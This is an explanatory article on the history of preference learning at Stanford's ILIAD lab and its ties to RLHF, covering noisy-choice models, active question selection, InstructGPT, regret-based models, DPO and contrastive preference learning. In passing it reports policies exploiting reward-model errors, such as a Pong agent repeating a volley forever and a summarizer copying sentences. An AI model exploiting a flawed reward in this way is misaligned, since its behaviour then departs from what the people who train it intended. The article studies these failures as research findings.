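# Stanford's ILIAD Lab in the history of preference learning and RLHF

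## The lab, its Berkeley origins and learning rewards from comparisons

The Stanford Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD) is a research lab that works on robots and other AI systems that interact with people. Dorsa Sadigh, an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering, leads it. Much of its earlier work is on preference learning. A person compares two behaviours, such as two ways for a car to change lanes, and picks the better one. From many such choices, a program estimates what the person wants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method AI companies use to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant, uses the same idea. People judge pieces of text, a program fits a model of their judgements, and the company then trains the language model to write text that this second model scores highly.

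Stanford ILIAD describes a theoretical aim and a practical one. The first is to formalize the interaction between people and machines, using tools from game theory, cognitive science, optimization and representation learning. The second is to develop robots that can safely "coordinate, collaborate, compete, or influence humans". Stanford ILIAD's *People* lists Sadigh as the only faculty member, with twelve doctoral students, half of whom have a second adviser. Erdem Bıyık, a co-author of many of the lab's papers on learning from comparisons, became a professor at the University of Southern California. Minae Kwon, who wrote her dissertation on scaling human feedback, went to Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. Sadigh is on partial leave from June 2025 to the end of May 2027, according to Stanford University's *Dorsa Sadigh*.

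Preference learning is now a smaller part of the lab's output than it used to be. Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* page lists thirty entries from 2025 and 2026, and only one has preference learning in its title, a paper on getting a four-legged robot to move expressively. Most of the others are about training robot policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation), on topics such as imitating demonstrations, collecting and filtering robot data, and reinforcement learning. In 2019, three of thirteen titles were about learning rewards from people, and preference papers appeared steadily into 2024. Titles are only a rough measure of the decline, since papers on other subjects can also use comparisons.

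### Why infer a reward at all

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number, with higher numbers for better behaviour. The system then looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Someone has to supply the rule, but for most of what people care about, nobody knows how to write it down. In the car example, a designer could reward progress and subtract points for passing close to other cars, but would have to decide how many seconds saved make up for half a metre less of gap. The car cuts in if the penalty is too small and never merges if it is too large. Either way, it may maximize its reward and still not drive as its passenger would like.

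Researchers call this the problem of value alignment, which means getting a system to act on what people actually want when any written statement of it is likely to be faulty. Anca Dragan, the Berkeley roboticist with whom Sadigh began her work on comparisons, has spent much of her career on it. In *What to optimize for*, a July 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Dragan recalled an intuition from graduate school that what to optimize is a deeper and harder question than how. In an earlier statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, she listed "value alignment or preference learning" as one research interest, explaining that current ways of building AI do not let designers avoid harmful side effects, even with narrow tools.

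An alternative to writing the reward is to infer it from behaviour. Stuart Russell proposed this approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. It reverses the usual procedure by starting with the behaviour of someone competent and finding a reward function which that behaviour would maximize. But too many reward functions fit. A reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration, and Ng and Russell had to add conditions to pick out a meaningful reward function.

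Learning from demonstrations also requires people who can give them. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out that people find it hard to demonstrate the motion of a robot arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and to say how much numerical reward a motion deserves. A person can say which of two finished motions is better without being able to perform either one or give it a score.

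Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Dragan changed the setting differently in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In earlier inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches from outside, and the person behaves as if nobody were learning. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot play a game together and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ, updates it as the person acts, and chooses actions to earn the person's reward. It does this without adopting the person's wants, so a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee itself.

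Since both players gain from a well-informed robot, the person has a reason to teach, and good teaching can differ from doing the job well. In an example from the 2016 paper, a person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Counting only the first round, she does best with two staples, worth 1.02 against 1.00 for one of each. But a robot that treats this as an expert's demonstration learns only that she prefers staples and makes ninety more, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent, it makes fifty of each, for a total of 51. Giving up 0.02 in the first round raises the total by about four.

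A comparison would be more direct. Asked whether she would rather have fifty of each or ninety staples, she would pick fifty of each, which is worth 50 to her, against 45.9 for the staples. The robot would learn what it needs from her answer without her having to work out how to teach it, though it would have to think of the right question first.

### CHAI and InterACT

Two Berkeley organizations are behind these ideas, and they overlap enough to be easily confused. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre within the Berkeley AI Research Lab. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) gives its objective as reorienting AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Russell was its faculty director then, and *Stuart Russell*, a profile from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also describes him as director. CHAI's *People* lists only one other faculty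 member, Satinder Singh Baveja of the University of Michigan.

CITRIS, a University of California research institute, says in *Anca Dragan* that she runs the InterACT lab. One of the lab's core problems is getting robots, cars, language models and recommendation systems to do what people want by learning from human feedback and modelling human decisions. Edge's *Anca Dragan*, a biography from her time as an assistant professor, lists her as one of CHAI's co-principal investigators. FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, lists her in *Anca Dragan* as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and associate professor at Berkeley. She started with robot arms and cars and now works on Gemini, Google's language model.

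### A model of noisy choice

To get from answers to a reward, a program needs an assumption about how the answers come about. Suppose people always chose the option with the higher reward. Each answer would then rule out every reward function that ranks the pair the other way, and a single slip of attention would rule out the true one for good. So most of this research assumes that people choose noisily, and that they are more likely to be right when more is at stake. The usual form is the Boltzmann-rational model, also called noisy rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward:

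P(A) = exp(b·R(A)) / Σ exp(b·R(X))

Here R is the reward, b is a number that is zero or more, and the sum runs over every option X the person could have chosen. For a demonstration that means everything she could have done, which for a moving car is a continuum of trajectories (a trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions), and the sum is hard to compute. For a comparison there are two terms. Dividing top and bottom by exp(b·R(A)) leaves

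P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R(A) − R(B))))

Statisticians know this two-option form as the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper from which RLHF for language models developed.

With b = 1, two options of equal reward give a coin toss. If A is ahead by 1, the person picks it 73% of the time, and if A is ahead by 2, 88% of the time. Each further unit of reward multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.7. The number b sets how closely choices follow the reward:

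| A's lead in reward | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |

At b = 0 the person answers at random whatever the options are, and as b grows her chance of making a mistake approaches zero. The table has 73% in it twice because only the product of b and the lead enters the formula, so a lead of 2 with b = 0.5 produces the same probabilities as a lead of 1 with b = 1. From these answers alone, nobody can tell a person who cares a lot and answers carelessly from one who cares less and answers carefully. Programmers often fix b at 1 and let the learned rewards set the scale. Nobody can learn the absolute level of reward from these answers either, because adding ten to every option leaves the probabilities unchanged.

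The program then learns by estimating which reward functions make the observed answers likely. Suppose it starts with even odds that a passenger is either cautious or in a hurry. Trajectory A keeps a wide gap and trajectory B arrives sooner. A's reward is 2 higher than B's under the cautious reward function, and 1 lower under the hurried one. She picks A. With b = 1, a cautious passenger would do that 88% of the time and a hurried one 27% of the time, so the probability that she is cautious rises from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. If she sees the same pair again and picks B, it drops to about 35%. The formula includes noise so that the program can recover from a mistaken answer, but it recovers correctly only if people make mistakes in roughly the way the formula describes.

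### From Berkeley to Stanford

Before she turned to preference learning, Sadigh worked in formal methods, a field that includes proving algorithms correct or incorrect. In Stanford Engineering's *Dorsa Sadigh*, she recalls spending the first three years of her doctorate on whether one can prove that autonomous cars will be safe. She then decided that one of the biggest difficulties was understanding how people interact with these cars and how the cars influence them. Dragan joined the Berkeley faculty when Sadigh was close to finishing her doctorate, and the two began to work together. Sadigh credits Dragan with making an academic career seem possible.

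Sadigh received her doctorate in 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Dorsa Sadigh*, and joined the Stanford faculty the same year. That July, she published the paper on learning from comparisons with Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia. ILIAD's work on preferences therefore begins with a paper from Berkeley.

She was briefly affiliated with CHAI, which lists her among its alumni as a doctoral student from 2012 to 2017. Those are the years of her whole doctorate, which overlapped with CHAI by only about a year because the centre opened in August 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. She returned in June 2020 to give a plenary talk at CHAI's annual workshop, according to Stanford ILIAD's *News*.

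The collaboration with Dragan lasted longer. Stanford ILIAD lists joint papers on cars that coordinate with people (2018), game-theoretic planning for autonomous vehicles (2019) and commonsense reasoning for robots (2024). Sadigh, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell were also among the many researchers who wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of what can go wrong with the method.

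It is at best a reasonable guess that the lab's founding 2017 paper grew out of the 2016 paper that introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The two papers share an author, Dragan, and a department, and in both a machine is uncertain about a reward that only the person knows. But Sadigh and colleagues say in the 2017 abstract that they build on label ranking, an existing branch of machine learning about putting options in order. The person's role also differs, since in the 2016 game the person can choose actions in order to teach, while in the 2017 paper the system chooses the questions and the person simply answers.

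Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had given CHAI $5.6 million at the center's launch, also recommended $6,500 to Stanford so that experts could travel to speak at an AI safety seminar Sadigh led. It classified the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The grant is evidence that Sadigh had contact with the AI safety community, but not of much more.

The $250,000 grant described in the Future of Life Institute's *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* (2023) funded a project that aimed to learn a mixture of reward functions from comparisons by a mixed set of people. The formula above shows why a mixture might be useful. If half the passengers favour trajectory A by 2 and the other half favour B by 2, with b = 1, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second 12%. The pooled answers come out at 50%, so a single reward function fitted to them gives both trajectories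 the same reward, as if no passenger had a preference.

The abstract also challenges the usual assumption that people approximately optimize the learned rewards. It states that in many safety-critical situations those rewards do not easily explain how people behave, because data are lacking or the reward function has the wrong structure. The challenge is limited, since more data or a better-structured reward function might still account for that behavior.

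## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

An answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information, and people soon tire of answering. Active preference learning tries to get more out of each answer by selecting the questions likely to be most informative. Two papers from the summer of 2017 did this in very different ways. Sadigh and colleagues wanted to find out how a person would like a car to drive, using few questions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train neural networks on tasks for which nobody could write down a reward.

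### Volume removal

In the driving problem, the reward is a weighted sum of five features that the researchers chose by hand: how close the car comes to the edge of the road, whether it stays in its lane, its speed relative to the limit, its heading, and how close it comes to another car. The program is given the features and learns the weights. Doubling all the weights never changes which of two trajectories has the higher reward, so the program uses only weight vectors of length one or less. These vectors fill a five-dimensional ball, and each point in the ball is a possible set of preferences.

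Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her dissertation, sets out the method in full. The program starts with a uniform distribution over the ball and then repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a sample of weight vectors from the current distribution.
2. It composes a question from scratch: a starting position for both cars, a path for the other car, and two trajectories that the person's car could physically drive in that situation.
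3. The person picks the trajectory she prefers.
4. The program multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the probability of her answer under the noisy-choice model.

If w is the vector of weights and φ is the feature totals of trajectory A minus those of trajectory B, then A's lead in reward is w·φ, the sum of each weight times the difference in its feature. The weight vectors for which w·φ is zero form a flat cut through the centre of the ball, with those that favour A on one side and those that favour B on the other. After an answer, the weight vectors that favour the rejected trajectory lose a larger share of their probability than the rest. The total probability lost across all weight vectors is the volume removed.

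Since nobody knows the answer in advance, the program picks the question for which even the less useful answer removes as much as possible:

max over φ of min( E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] )

Here E is the average over the current distribution of w. The average of 1 − P(A | w) is the program's estimate of the probability that the person will answer B, so the rule picks the question on which the program's prediction is closest to 50–50.

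Picking the best question at each step may not give the best series of questions, but Sadigh proves a limit on the loss. Without errors from sampling or the search, the program removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks about three times as many questions.

She tested the method on simulated drivers with known weights and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the known ones. It did better than a version that didn't optimize its questions and one that searched a fixed set of ready-made questions. The advantage over the ready-made set disappeared when the program could choose any feature difference without having to find two trajectories that produce it. So composing questions from scratch seems to help because informative pairs of real trajectories are hard to find.

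The evidence from people is weaker. Each participant in the user study answered ten questions, and the program started from a reference distribution of weights instead of the uniform one. Participants preferred the trajectory based on their learned weights to trajectories based on altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh concluded that the study did not yet show that people could use the method to personalize a car, and she blamed the limited features and the simulator. Given the reference distribution, the small number of questions and the similar weights, it is hard to tell how much the answers affected the outcome.

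### Comparisons for deep reinforcement learning

Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-chosen features with a neural network that assigned a reward to each moment of a video game or robot simulation. They summed these rewards to get the reward for a clip. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the current reward estimate, and the policy's attempts supplied new clips to compare. They fitted the network with the Bradley-Terry model, modified to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one option is far better.

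On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The results with human answers come from a single run per task, and on two tasks one of the authors gave the answers. On seven Atari games, the results with 5,500 comparisons were mixed. In Enduro, a racing game, the policy did better than one trained on the real score with the same algorithm, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

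The backflip best shows why the method is useful. Nine hundred comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to train a simulated one-legged robot to do one backflip after another and land upright each time. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for that, and a person can't demonstrate it with a one-legged body.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained three reward networks on different random samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. The paper called the method a crude approximation and said that ideally it would pick questions by the expected value of the information their answers would give.

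The timing of the comparisons mattered a great deal. In one experiment, the researchers collected them all at the start of training. The policy then learned to do things that those comparisons did not cover, and the reward network's errors led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley forever. Even a perfect choice among early clips could not have prevented this, because the clips that would have exposed the problem did not exist yet.

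There was also less reason to limit the number of questions in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". The paper estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. Halving the number of questions would have saved $18. The number of questions matters much more for Sadigh's problem, because someone setting up her own car has to answer them herself and can't hire contractors to do it.

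### Whether one method descends from the other

RLHF for language models grew out of Christiano and colleagues' paper, which fits a reward to comparisons with the same formula as Sadigh and colleagues' paper. But the citations do not support the idea that RLHF descends from Sadigh's work. Christiano and colleagues are specific about whose work they build on, and they do not cite Sadigh and colleagues.

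Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as 2012 work by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag. That work assumed a reward that is linear in hand-coded features, as Sadigh's does, and asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with neural networks and the trajectories with short clips. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort. Their way of eliciting answers follows a 2012 method by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who had tested it only on simulated answers.

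Christiano and colleagues have a looser link to Berkeley. They describe their setting as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dragan helped develop, where the person can only state preferences. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence through conversation, but on the published evidence, the two methods developed in parallel from some shared earlier work.

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) mention choosing questions by the variance of reward estimates, as Christiano and colleagues did, and object that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of questions needed. A year later, the lab cited both 2017 papers in the work that corrected its own method.

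### From volume removal to information gain

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) made that correction in *Asking Easy Questions*. They proved that under volume removal, showing a person the same trajectory twice is an optimal question. The two options have equal reward whatever the weights are, so the noisy-choice model gives each a probability of one half. Each weight vector then loses half its probability, and this counts as removing half the volume, the most that any question with two options can guarantee. But once the program rescales the probabilities to sum to one, the distribution is the same as before.

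Questions that are almost this bad also score well. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal leads it to ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the largest expected information gain:

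information gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a question with two options, it is 1 when the chances are 50–50 and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term measures the program's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second measures the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights she might have. A good question is therefore one that the program can't predict and the person can easily answer.

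To see how the two rules differ, suppose there are only two hypotheses about a person, equally likely. Under one, A is better than B by some amount, and under the other, B is better by the same amount.

| Lead of the better option | Chance that she picks it | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical trajectories) | 50% | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 1/2 | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 1/2 | 0.47 bits |
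| Very large | Nearly 100% | 1/2 | Nearly 1 bit |

The program expects A and B equally often in every row, so its own uncertainty is always 1 bit. With a lead of 2, the person's uncertainty is 0.53 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.47. The volume-removal score is the same throughout because it depends only on the program's overall prediction: 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, or 1 − (1/4 + 1/4). (The printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging them over the hypotheses, which would give the clean split in the last row a score of 0. Averaging first, as the paper does elsewhere, gives 1/2, and the theorem still holds.)

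The 2017 rule scored a question by the less useful of its two possible answers. The 2019 paper, which criticizes that rule, restates it using the expected value over both answers. With two options this makes no difference, since both versions score a question highest when the prediction is 50–50, as Sadigh had already shown.

Sadigh also replaced the logistic function in the update with a simpler one to speed up the calculation, and this difference could matter more. The simpler function lowers the probability of weights that disagree with an answer and leaves the rest unchanged, so comparing two identical trajectories removes nothing. If the program also used this function to score its questions, the rows of the table would score 0, 0.32, 0.43 and nearly 0.5, the same order as under information gain. The dissertation writes both functions with the same symbol, so it is unclear which one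 the program used for scoring. The flaw exists when the rule uses the logistic function, but it may never have affected the original program.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck at a local optimum, and these questions tend to be more useful than the global optimum.

The researchers compared the two rules with 15 people using driving and ball-tossing simulations, and 12 people watching a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. In both simulations, they were also significantly less likely to say that they could not tell the options apart when answering these questions. At the end of the simulation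 studies, people preferred the behaviour learned through information gain. The researchers did not run this last test on the Fetch because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long.

Participants had ranked the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, so people who haven't done this may answer less consistently. The rule also relies on the noisy-choice model to predict which questions are easy. That model treats a comparison as hard only when the difference in reward is small, so it does not account for other sources of difficulty, such as having to watch two cars at once.

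Information gain also gives a natural stopping point. If each question carries a penalty, measured on the same scale as information gain, the program should stop when the penalty for every remaining question exceeds the information it is expected to provide.

Bıyık and Sadigh extended the lab's work on active learning by having the program prepare a batch of dissimilar questions at once. People answer somewhat more questions this way but wait less for each. Later work from the lab used demonstrations to narrow down the likely rewards before asking people for comparisons.

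### Active selection for language models

Two studies from 2026 came to opposite conclusions about whether actively choosing comparisons helps with language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model being trained wrote several responses to each prompt, and an AI judge compared pairs of them. The active method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, and then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward.

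For models of up to 7 billion parameters, active selection was no better than random selection at producing responses that the judges preferred, even with stronger judges from the GPT-5 family. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round. It did help the small model Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed when trained on random pairs. With two of the judges, Gemma-2B's average accuracy on standard tests fell by 10 to 12 percentage points after training on random pairs, but hardly fell with active selection.

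In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the comparisons. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models and used a group of small reward networks to estimate how good each response was and how uncertain the estimate was. Their two new selection rules favour pairs in which one response is likely to be much better than the other. These rules beat both random selection and a rule that picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

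The source of the responses may explain much of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues chose among responses from a single model, which are likely to be similar in quality, so a random pair is about as useful as any other. When the responses come from 30 models of very different sizes, a random pair can easily be a poor one, so selecting pairs can help more. The selection rules are a less likely explanation, because both favoured pairs with a large difference in estimated reward.

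Looking for large differences is an odd way to learn what someone wants. When all the plausible reward functions agree that one response is far better, the program can already predict the answer, so the information gain is close to zero. Melikidze and colleagues may still choose that pair, since it can be a good training example for the language model. Sadigh's goal is instead to learn what the person wants, and success at one goal is little evidence of success at the other.

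Both studies also used AI judges, whose answers cost little, so saving a few calls to them doesn't justify twenty times the computing. Saving hours of a doctor's time might, but neither study tested that.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee on the number of answers needed that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem. Earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case. The paper also offers a simpler rule that picks questions one at a time by their uncertainty.

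### Recent work on robots and rewards

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses the 2017 idea of composing questions from scratch to guarantee how much of the space of possible weights each answer removes. The program chooses a direction in which to cut the space, then increases the difference between the two trajectories until it is large enough to mean something to the person. This avoids the problem of 4.9 against 5.1 metres per second without using information gain, at least when the robot can produce trajectories that differ by that much. But the method treats each answer as a firm constraint, so it has less protection against mistakes than the noisy-choice model.

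The main recent example at Stanford is the paper on expressive four-legged robots by Jaden Clark, Donald Hejna and Sadigh, which ILIAD lists for 2025. It combines comparisons with guidance in language. Much of the other work has moved to the University of Southern California with Bıyık. His group's publication list for 2026 includes a paper on making active reward learning more efficient, and *Robometer*, which uses comparisons of trajectories to train general-purpose reward models for robots. Another paper, with Russell and Dragan among its authors, has people describe in words how one trajectory should differ from another. A robot can learn more from a remark such as "stay further from the glass" than from a choice between two options, because the remark can specify which feature to change and in which direction.

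## Learning behaviour from comparisons without a reward model

### RLHF moves to language models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon, Christiano and others at OpenAI applied the two-stage method of Christiano's 2017 paper to text, first fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning. They started from GPT-2, an early language model, and paid workers to pick the best of four continuations of a passage. With 5,000 of these choices, the model learned to write in a requested style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. With 60,000, it learned to summarize, mostly by copying whole sentences and skipping the preamble. The workers may have encouraged this, since some checked a summary's accuracy by looking for copied sentences.

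The policy in this work maximizes the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that reply, and π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability. The number β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model in training can start producing text unlike the text the reward model was trained on.

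*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used the method to make a general assistant. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by forty contractors. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

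A robot's policy chooses an action many times a second, and each action affects what it can do next. In RLHF for language models, the whole reply counts as a single action. The prompt is the situation, the reward is given once the reply is complete, and training doesn't account for what the user writes next. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit. It makes learning much easier, but it also makes it easy to overlook the question of what people are judging when they compare two pieces of behaviour.

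### Partial return and regret

A clip of a robot usually stops before the task is finished, so a person judging it may consider where the robot has ended up. The usual model of choice leaves this out. It adds up the rewards within the segment, a sum called the partial return, and puts the sums for the two segments into the noisy-choice formula. Both of the 2017 papers did this. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, none of them from Sadigh's lab, proposed using regret instead. When actions have predictable results, it is

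regret = V*(start) − ( partial return + V*(end) )

where V* is the most total reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. Regret is therefore what the segment cost compared with the best possible behaviour.

In their example, every step earns −1 until the robot reaches its goal. Suppose it starts five steps away. Two steps towards the goal earn −2 and leave it three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction also earn −2 but leave it seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each segment 50% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) ≈ 98%.

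Regret measures the quality of decisions even when luck affects the outcome. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it was still a poor decision. The shortfall from each action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q* is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and behaving optimally afterwards. The negative of this shortfall is the optimal advantage, A*(s, a), which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages.

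Knox and colleagues tested the two models on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers removed people who did badly on a test of understanding or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error (log loss) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for a coin toss. Neither model predicted these people well. The regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%.

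With about 90 preferences or fewer, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the other model. With about 180 or more, rewards learned under either model always did. The researchers had taught participants what counted as reward, so the study is about how people judge progress towards a goal that someone else has set.

Knox and colleagues also asked whether unlimited answers could recover the reward, or at least a reward function with the same best policies. This property is called identifiability. They proved that the regret model has it and that the partial-return model can fail in three ways:

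- *People answer without error.* Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances, and a safe option is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it stops being worth taking if the prize falls to 9. Someone who compares partial returns gives the same answers in both cases: winning is better than playing safe, which is better than losing.
- *The task can end sooner or later.* Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns a cost of 1 into a gain of 1. The robot should now stay away from the goal for ever, but the addition cancels out when people compare segments of equal length.
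- *Segments are one step long.* The answers then carry no information about how much future reward should count.

These proofs assume that people answer according to the model in question, so they give a reason to want people to judge by regret, but no evidence that people do.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), which Dragan co-authored, offers an explanation for why partial return has worked so well even if regret is the better description. A program that assumes partial return fits a number to each step of a segment. If people actually judge by regret, that number is an estimate of the advantage. An exact advantage function makes a very good reward function, because it has the same best policies as the true reward and shows which action is best at each step without looking ahead. An estimated one is riskier,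 since small errors can make looping forever or ending the task early earn the most reward.

For language models, only the interpretation changes. When a reply is a single action, the same code picks the reply with the highest score, whether that score is a reward or an advantage. But the regret interpretation removes the assumption that nothing after the current reply matters, even in a conversation with many turns. The 2023 paper calls this assumption unexplained.

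### Two ways to drop the reward model

In May 2023, two groups at Stanford independently found ways to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, started from the Q-function, which many reinforcement learning programs learn anyway. It gives the total reward to expect from an action if the program then follows its current policy. This total is the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next, so the program can recover the reward by subtraction:

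r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

Here V(s′) is the value of the next situation, and γ sets how much future reward counts. The program puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts Q to fit people's answers. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward, so Q could grow without limit. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by penalizing large implied rewards. On standard tests with real human feedback, the method was competitive with much larger reward models and varied less between runs. It still needs reinforcement learning to improve the policy and still assumes partial return.

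Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed reinforcement learning as well. Sadigh was not an author. Their method, DPO, starts from the penalized reward that OpenAI had used, for which mathematicians already knew the best policy:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the original model's probabilities and raises those of replies with high reward. Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, which makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is far too expensive to calculate. Solving for the reward gives

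r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels:

P(A over B) = logistic( β log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) )

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training adjusts the language model π until this formula makes the observed answers likely. Suppose β is 1 and the model has doubled the probability of reply A and halved that of reply B. The formula then predicts that people choose A 80% of the time. With β at 0.1, the same change predicts only 53%, so the model has to move much further from the original to fit the same answers.

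Each training step raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the model's implied rewards rank the rejected reply higher. Without this weighting, training could make the model write nonsense.

Hejna and Sadigh showed that their method becomes DPO when there is only one step, and they described the DPO paper as concurrent work.

### Contrastive preference learning

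That October, the two groups collaborated on *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023), which extended direct training to behaviour with many steps. Rafailov, DPO's first author, proposed the central link between advantages and probabilities. Sadigh was also an author, as were Knox and Scott Niekum, who had worked on the regret model.

The derivation of CPL starts from the regret model. If σ⁺ is the segment a person preferred and σ⁻ the one she rejected, then

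P(σ⁺ over σ⁻) = logistic( Σ γᵗ A*(σ⁺) − Σ γᵗ A*(σ⁻) )

where each sum runs over the steps t of a segment. A program could try to learn the advantages and then derive a policy from them, but a valid advantage function has to satisfy a constraint that is very hard to enforce with a large neural network.

CPL avoids this with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The number α sets the size of the bonus. Under this rule, the best policy has a simple relation to the advantage:

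π*(a | s) = exp( A*(s, a) / α ), and so A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

The advantage of an action is a constant times the log of the probability that the best policy takes it. Substituting this into the regret model removes the advantages, and replacing the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, leaves a loss to minimize:

loss = −log logistic( Σ γᵗ α log π(σ⁺) − Σ γᵗ α log π(σ⁻) )

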